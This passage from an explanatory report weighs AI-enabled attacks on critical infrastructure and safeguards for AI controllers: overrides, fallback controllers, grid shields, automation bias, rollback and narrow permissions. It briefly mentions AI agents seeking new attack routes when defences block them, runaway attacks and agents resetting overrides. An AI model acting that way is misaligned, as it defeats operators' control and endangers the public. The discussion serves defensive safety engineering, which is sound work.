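The prediction also covers 19 countries, so it could come true even if the risk in each were small. If each country had a 1.8% chance of such an event each year, the chance of at least one in two years would be about 50%. Wam Voster, the Gartner analyst, says the cause could be as small as "a misplaced decimal point", which would be an ordinary software fault like the wrong number at the level crossing.

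Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, expects attacks on operational technology to kill people. His forecast has better support than Gartner's because it is fairly close to what has already happened. Attackers have reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant and cut off electricity in winter, and attacks on hospitals' office computers have probably contributed to deaths. The forecast doesn't depend on AI, which would mainly affect how soon and how often such attacks succeed.

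Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has raised the possibility of a runaway attack, which keeps spreading after the attackers lose control of it. Ordinary malicious software has already done this. In June 2017 attackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and within hours it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk. The US government estimated the damage at $10 billion. NotPetya could use only the methods its programmers had given it, whereas an AI agent could look for new ones when a defence blocked it, as agents have done in tests. But the agent would need computing power to keep running, and defenders could try to cut that off.

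The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious. The report, published in February, said that AI was already helping attackers but that nobody had reported an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. It also said that experts disagree widely about the chance of people losing control of AI. Its description of cyberattacks was soon out of date, at least in simulation, because a model finished AISI's 32-step office test two months later.

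The most extreme forecasts concern human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break such scenarios into steps: something goes wrong and spreads widely, people fail to stop it, and they then fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence, because showing that a failure can spread does not show that the damage would be beyond repair. The paper does not estimate a probability.

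Blackouts and hospital attacks provide evidence only about the earlier steps. Electricity returned to Spain within a day, and American hospitals were treating their usual number of patients again within three weeks. These recoveries relied on help from places that still worked, so a failure that hit every region at once would be harder to repair. Even then, a disaster that killed thousands would be very far from causing human extinction, since people live in many different conditions and some hardly depend on these systems.

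Other people in security think talk of catastrophe distracts from crimes that are already happening. Marcus Hutchins's observation that most attackers only need to trick somebody into revealing a password supports this view. So does the estimate that ransomware attacks, most of them before capable AI agents existed, caused about 12 deaths a year among Medicare patients alone.

A rare disaster can matter as much as a common crime. A blackout that killed 600 people once every 50 years would cause 12 deaths a year on average. Whether to prioritize rare disasters or common crimes therefore depends on how often such disasters will happen and how much worse than past blackouts they could be. Gartner, Lee and Martin give reasons to worry about both, but nobody has measured either.

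## What is known about safeguards

The strongest evidence about safeguards comes from equipment that overrides people, such as automatic brakes that stop a train when its driver passes a red signal. Evidence on safeguards designed for AI comes mostly from simulations, small experiments and expert advice.

### Brakes that override the driver

*Command, controlling and signalling*, from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, cites estimates that the Train Protection and Warning System removed about 85% of the danger from trains passing red signals on main lines. Nobody has died there in an accident caused by a train passing a red signal since the regulations requiring train protection came into force.

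ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) summarises research by Andrew Evans of Imperial College London. Among the European train accidents he studied, the share caused by trains passing red signals fell from 40% in the 1990s to 21% in the 2010s, which he attributes to train protection. Accidents overall fell by about 6% a year. These figures imply that, over 20 years, accidents caused by passing red signals fell by about 85% and other accidents by about 62%. Train protection probably explains much of the difference, but railways were also becoming safer for other reasons.

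An override that stops a train may not keep it stopped if the driver can reset it. The accident investigators' *Report 27/2007* (2007) describes a freight train at Purley in 2006 that the system stopped after it passed a red signal. The driver immediately reset the system and drove on without speaking to the signaller. *Report 04/2021 Chalfont & Latimer* (2021) describes a similar reset in 2020, after which a passenger train headed for an occupied platform and nearly hit another train. An operator who uses an override to stop an AI agent should therefore make sure the agent can't reset it.

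Overrides can also fail when something they depend on fails. ORR points out that train protection needs reliable brakes and enough grip between wheel and rail. It also needs correct data. On the Cambrian line in Wales in October 2017, temporary speed limits disappeared from the signalling computer after a restart, but the signallers' display still showed them as loaded. One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit should have been 30 km/h.

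### A simple controller behind a learned one

In a Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs a machine, and a simpler, thoroughly checked controller takes over when the machine gets close to danger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simpler controller doesn't need the learned one's abilities, because it only has to keep the machine safe or return it to safety. For example, a controller that can only brake may be enough to protect a train driven by a much more complicated one.

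Deciding when to switch is harder. Suppose an AI controller fills a 100 m³ water tank at up to 2 m³ a minute, and the inlet valve takes three minutes to close. Up to 6 m³ can flow in while it closes, so the override must start closing the valve by the time the tank holds 94 m³. If the valve is old and might take five minutes, the override must start at 90 m³, and the AI can no longer use the top tenth of the tank.

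*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in more complicated machines. Engineers have to calculate the conditions from which the simple controller can definitely recover. If their estimate is too generous, the override acts too late, and if it is too cautious, the override interrupts the AI unnecessarily. Safeguards that correct individual commands can also switch on and off rapidly near a limit, which wears out equipment. In the tank, engineers could prevent this by returning control to the AI only after the level has fallen to 80 m³.

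Jäger and colleagues tested their version on a wheeled robot that followed a path. It kept the robot safe when they introduced faults, and choosing a controller took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time available for each command. But their model of the robot had only two variables, its sideways distance from the path and the error in its direction. A national grid has thousands, which makes the safe conditions much harder to calculate.

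In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a related safeguard on a small simulated grid after a line failure. Before each action, a "shield" simulated the next step and blocked the action if it would overload a line. Each test ran for 200 steps or until the grid collapsed.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line load | Average vetoes |
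|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, without a shield | 50 | 121% of the limit | 0 |
| Learned, with a shield | 158 | 114% | 24 |
| Two-level design, with a shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped but did not keep every line within its limit. Vetoing an action usually meant doing nothing, which can't relieve a line that the original failure has already overloaded. On a larger grid, the learned controller survived all 200 steps without a shield, so that test provides no evidence that the shield improved survival. The paper is a single-author preprint that still contains drafting notes, so these numbers need independent confirmation.

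A limit on a setting is a simpler safeguard than a second controller. An attack on France's blood service changed a cold-room setting to 110°C, though alarms allowed staff to save the stock. A controller that refused any setting above 10°C would have rejected the change. But an attacker who controls the device may be able to change a limit stored in its software. A separate thermostat with no network connection would be much harder to defeat remotely.

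Safety limits that disconnect a machine can protect it at the expense of the wider system, as they did in the 2025 Iberian blackout. Many renewable plants disconnected before the voltage reached their grid-connection threshold, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). Some had their protection set below the regulatory limit.

### What a safe state is

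An override needs a safe state to move the system into. A stopped train is usually safe, but a whole power grid has no equivalent state, because cutting everyone off is the harm operators are trying to prevent.

| Service | Safest available state | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | Trains stopped | Passengers can't stay there indefinitely |
| Power grid | Some customers cut off to keep the rest supplied | Operators must choose the right amount quickly |
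| Payments | Transfers held without losing or repeating any | People and firms soon need the money |
| Benefits | Usual payments continue during a check | The agency may have to recover overpayments |

ORR explains that railways can't leave trains stopped for long, so staff move them under special procedures while the signalling is broken. These procedures rely on staff communicating well and following rules, with few engineering controls to catch mistakes. Stopping trains because an AI model has failed could therefore replace one danger with another if the railway can't restart them safely.

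Cutting off customers did not stop the Iberian collapse, because this measure helps when generation is short but can make high voltage worse. Restarting a grid is difficult to rehearse because a full rehearsal would require a deliberate blackout. Spain's competition regulator has warned that the country's restart process has never been fully tested, according to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

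A payment system can pause only briefly. The *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2012), from international committees of central banks and securities regulators, call for critical systems to resume within two hours and finish the day's settlement by the end of that day. When staff switch off a faulty fraud model, they need a simpler rule for live payments, such as approving small ones and holding large transfers to new recipients. This fallback lets some fraud through and delays some honest customers, but the bank can set limits on both beforehand.

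AI that only forecasts is easier to replace. A grid operator could switch to a formula based on demand at the same hour last week. If the formula's error were 4% instead of the model's 1.6%, an operator expecting demand of 8,000 megawatts might have to pay for about 190 megawatts of extra reserve, but customers would keep their power.

### When a person has time to intervene

A person can prevent harm only if she can notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the damage is done. Thapa and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the total time from unsafe behaviour to containment. A detector that responds in one second offers little protection if getting permission to act takes 20 minutes.

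The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Operators were connecting and disconnecting important voltage equipment by hand, which slowed their response, and they had too little time to confer. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes, but they spread the fault to more servers. They would have done better to stop trading before diagnosing the fault.

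Sharma and Pursiainen suggest different kinds of oversight for different tasks. Automatic systems would balance electrical loads within milliseconds, under limits people set in advance. People would supervise routine maintenance systems and could interrupt them. Actions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after a failure, would require a person's approval. This seems sensible, but approval is useful only if the person is likely to notice a bad recommendation.

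### Automation bias and lost skills

People often rely on a computer's output even when they have the information to see that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer that usually alerted them when they needed to respond. When it failed to alert them, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although reliable instruments contradicted it.

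These rates can illustrate the effect on track inspection. Suppose a model examines pictures of 10,000 cracked rails and misses 5% of them. An engineer then checks all the pictures and always confirms the cracks the model found.

| Inspection | Cracks missed |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone, with the unaided students' error rate | 300 |
| Model alone | 500 |
| Model, then an engineer who checks as carefully as before | 15 |
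| Model, then an engineer with the aided students' error rate | 205 |

The biased engineer still finds more than half of the cracks that the model missed. But if a railway assumed she would check as carefully as before, it would underestimate by a factor of almost 14 how many cracks both she and the model miss.

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Control-room engineers might do better than radiologists if they quickly see the results of their decisions, but they might also be under more time pressure.

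Relying on AI may also weaken people's skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22% of the examinations they performed without AI. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

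Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognising an instrument failure. If the same is true of grid operators, they will need to practise working out what has gone wrong as well as opening and closing switches by hand.

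Real failures are too rare to give staff enough practice. If an AI system fails once every five years and five teams share the shifts, each team will face a failure about once every 25 years. Regular drills without the AI are probably the only way to keep the fallback usable, although each drill takes staff time and can cause a mistake if it involves live equipment.

### Drift, staged release and rollback

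Operators can detect drift by comparing a model's predictions with what happened. This works well for electricity demand, because actual demand is known soon after the forecast, but it works badly for cracked rails, because nobody learns about a missed crack until another inspection finds it or the rail breaks.

Suppose a railway independently confirms 100 cracks a year, and its model normally misses 5% of them. The railway investigates if the model misses ten or more in a year. This rule would raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal years. But if the miss rate doubled to 10%, the rule would detect the change in only about 55% of years. To detect the change sooner, the railway would have to confirm many more cracks.

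Operators can also look for unusual outputs, such as a predicted repair date far outside the normal range. CISA and its partners recommend this for maintenance models. It can catch a sudden fault before the correct answer is known, but it will miss a model whose outputs are consistently wrong but within the normal range.

Staged release means giving a new model to a few sites first. CrowdStrike's outage shows why this can help, but Microsoft's shows that a fault can stay hidden throughout a gradual release. With AI, timing also matters, because a staged release in June doesn't test the model in winter conditions. A safer first stage is to run the new model alongside the old one without letting it act, and have people examine the cases where the two disagree. This finds many new mistakes with little effort, but it misses mistakes that both models make.

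Restoring an old version of a program usually restores its old behaviour, but a machine-learning model restored with the same parameters may perform differently if the conditions around it have changed. Suppose a railway replaces its cameras in March, retrains its model in April and finds the new model faulty in June. The February model learned from pictures taken by the old cameras, so it may perform even worse. Ordinary software can have this problem too, as Knight found when it went back to an older version, but a learned model's dependence on data makes it harder to predict whether the old version will still work.

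Rolling back to an older model may also fail to remove poisoned data, because the older model could have learned from the same false records. Investigators may not know when an attacker added them. A bank that uses a supplier's model may not be able to roll back if the supplier has withdrawn the earlier version. Thapa and colleagues recommend plans for isolating suspect models, data and document collections, but warn that many of the necessary tools are still prototypes. An operator therefore needs a non-AI fallback as well as an old copy of the model.

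### Separate networks and narrow permissions

An AI system that analyses a power station's data doesn't need access to its controls. CISA and its partners recommend that the control network send data to the AI system without giving that system continuous access to the network. With this setup, an attacker who takes over the AI system can read or falsify its analysis but has no direct route to the controls.

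The separation is incomplete if people act on the AI's advice, because an operator can read a dangerous recommendation on one screen and type it into another. Configuration mistakes can also undo the separation, as happened when attackers targeted a Polish heating plant through a shared mobile network. Data that leave the plant need protection too, because network diagrams and details of safety systems can help someone plan an attack.

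Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do even if it misreads its instructions or follows an attacker's. If the payment system lets a purchasing agent pay only approved suppliers, at most £500 each time and ten times a day, the agent can lose at most £5,000 a day. But the limits have to cover all agents together, since 100 agents with the same permissions could lose £500,000 a day.

Permissions are harder to set for general tools. A command line can do thousands of things, and an agent that repairs servers may need to delete files. Requiring a person to approve deletions would help, at least until she sees so many harmless requests that she approves them without checking. Making deletions reversible for a few days would be safer, because she would have time to discover a mistake. A completed payment or a chemical release can't be reversed this way.

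### What the agencies recommend

CISA and its partners hold people responsible for functional safety, which fits their warning against letting language models make safety decisions. The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. Their guidance asks operators to do the following:

- list every AI component and the equipment that depends on it
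- record the AI's inputs and outputs, and log its actions under a separate identity
- set thresholds for returning to ordinary automation or manual control
- plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system
- require suppliers to disclose AI features and let operators switch them off

The guidance is voluntary expert advice. The agencies do not compare sites that followed it with sites that didn't, and they give no data on how much skill operators lose. Several companies that sell security products, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to the guidance. The advice may still be right, but independent tests would be useful before operators spend heavily on monitoring products.

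The recommendations can also conflict. The agencies encourage operators to keep refining models with new data, which can correct drift. But operators need new evidence that each retrained model is safe. An operator with few staff may reasonably retrain less often and test each version more thoroughly.

### Legal duties

The EU AI Act (2024) classes AI as high-risk if it is used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example. A demand forecast that a company uses only to buy electricity would probably fall outside this category, even though a bad forecast can contribute to a shortage.

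The Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and design for human oversight. Sharma and Pursiainen note that it permits fully automated operation, but requires that people be able to oversee it. Designers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. The experiments on students and radiologists suggest that awareness alone will not prevent that bias.

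The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for safety components in the listed infrastructure now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, begin on 2 August 2028.

Trains and signalling fall under EU rail law, and the Act mainly requires lawmakers to consider its high-risk requirements when they write future rail rules. The Act's main duties will therefore not apply directly to an AI model in a signalling system on either date. AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits is high-risk from December 2027. So is AI that scores people's credit, though the credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

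The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems must report a serious incident as soon as they establish a likely link to their system, and within set time limits after learning of the incident.

| Outcome of the AI failure | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

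The word "irreversible" could exclude many blackouts, because engineers usually restore power. A blackout would still count if the AI failure led to a death or serious damage. A dangerous command that an override blocked would not count, so these reports will provide little evidence of how often safeguards prevent harm.

Financial firms already have broader duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, treats AI like other technology a firm depends on. Firms must test their systems, plan how to leave important suppliers, and report major incidents within four hours of classifying them as major and no later than 24 hours after discovering them. Since March 2025, British rules have required banks and many other firms to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and stay within it, even in severe but plausible conditions.

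These rules cover an outage whether a learned model or ordinary code caused it. They are less suited to errors that don't interrupt the service. A model could wrongly reject loan applications for six months without causing an outage, so the firm would need other checks to find the harm.

### False stops and the cost of doing without AI

Every safeguard can fail or intervene unnecessarily. Suppose an AI controller would cause ten dangerous events in a decade, and an override prevents 90% of them but causes one of its own. The total falls from ten to two. If the AI would cause only one such event, the same override raises the total from one to 1.1. The value of an override therefore depends on the AI's failure rate, which operators often don't know.

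Designers can reduce false stops by making an override act only at the last safe moment. The US Air Force uses this approach in a system that pulls an F-16 fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* says the designers ranked avoiding unnecessary warnings above saving the aircraft. Pilots would have good reason to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

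Cost also affects which safeguards are installed. Evans (1996), in *The economics of automatic train protection in Britain*, reviewed the decision not to install full train protection across the main lines. Full protection would have saved lives, but its costs far outweighed its benefits. Britain later installed the cheaper system that ORR credits with removing most of the danger from trains passing red signals. A simple limit that covers the worst failures may likewise save more lives than a complex AI monitor that few operators can afford.

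Withholding AI can also lead to deaths. In a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than expected from human drivers. The range was wide, from 39% to 99%, and the company studied its own cars, but even the low end is a large reduction. If cities had banned the cars because they might block streets in a power cut, more people could have been injured in ordinary traffic.

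The same argument applies to track inspection, where a model can find defects in camera images without anyone going onto the line. The argument is strongest when the railway keeps its existing inspections as well, because a crack the model misses then leaves the railway no worse off than before. If the railway cancels those inspections to pay for the cameras, it loses its second chance to find a crack and its best way of learning what the model misses.
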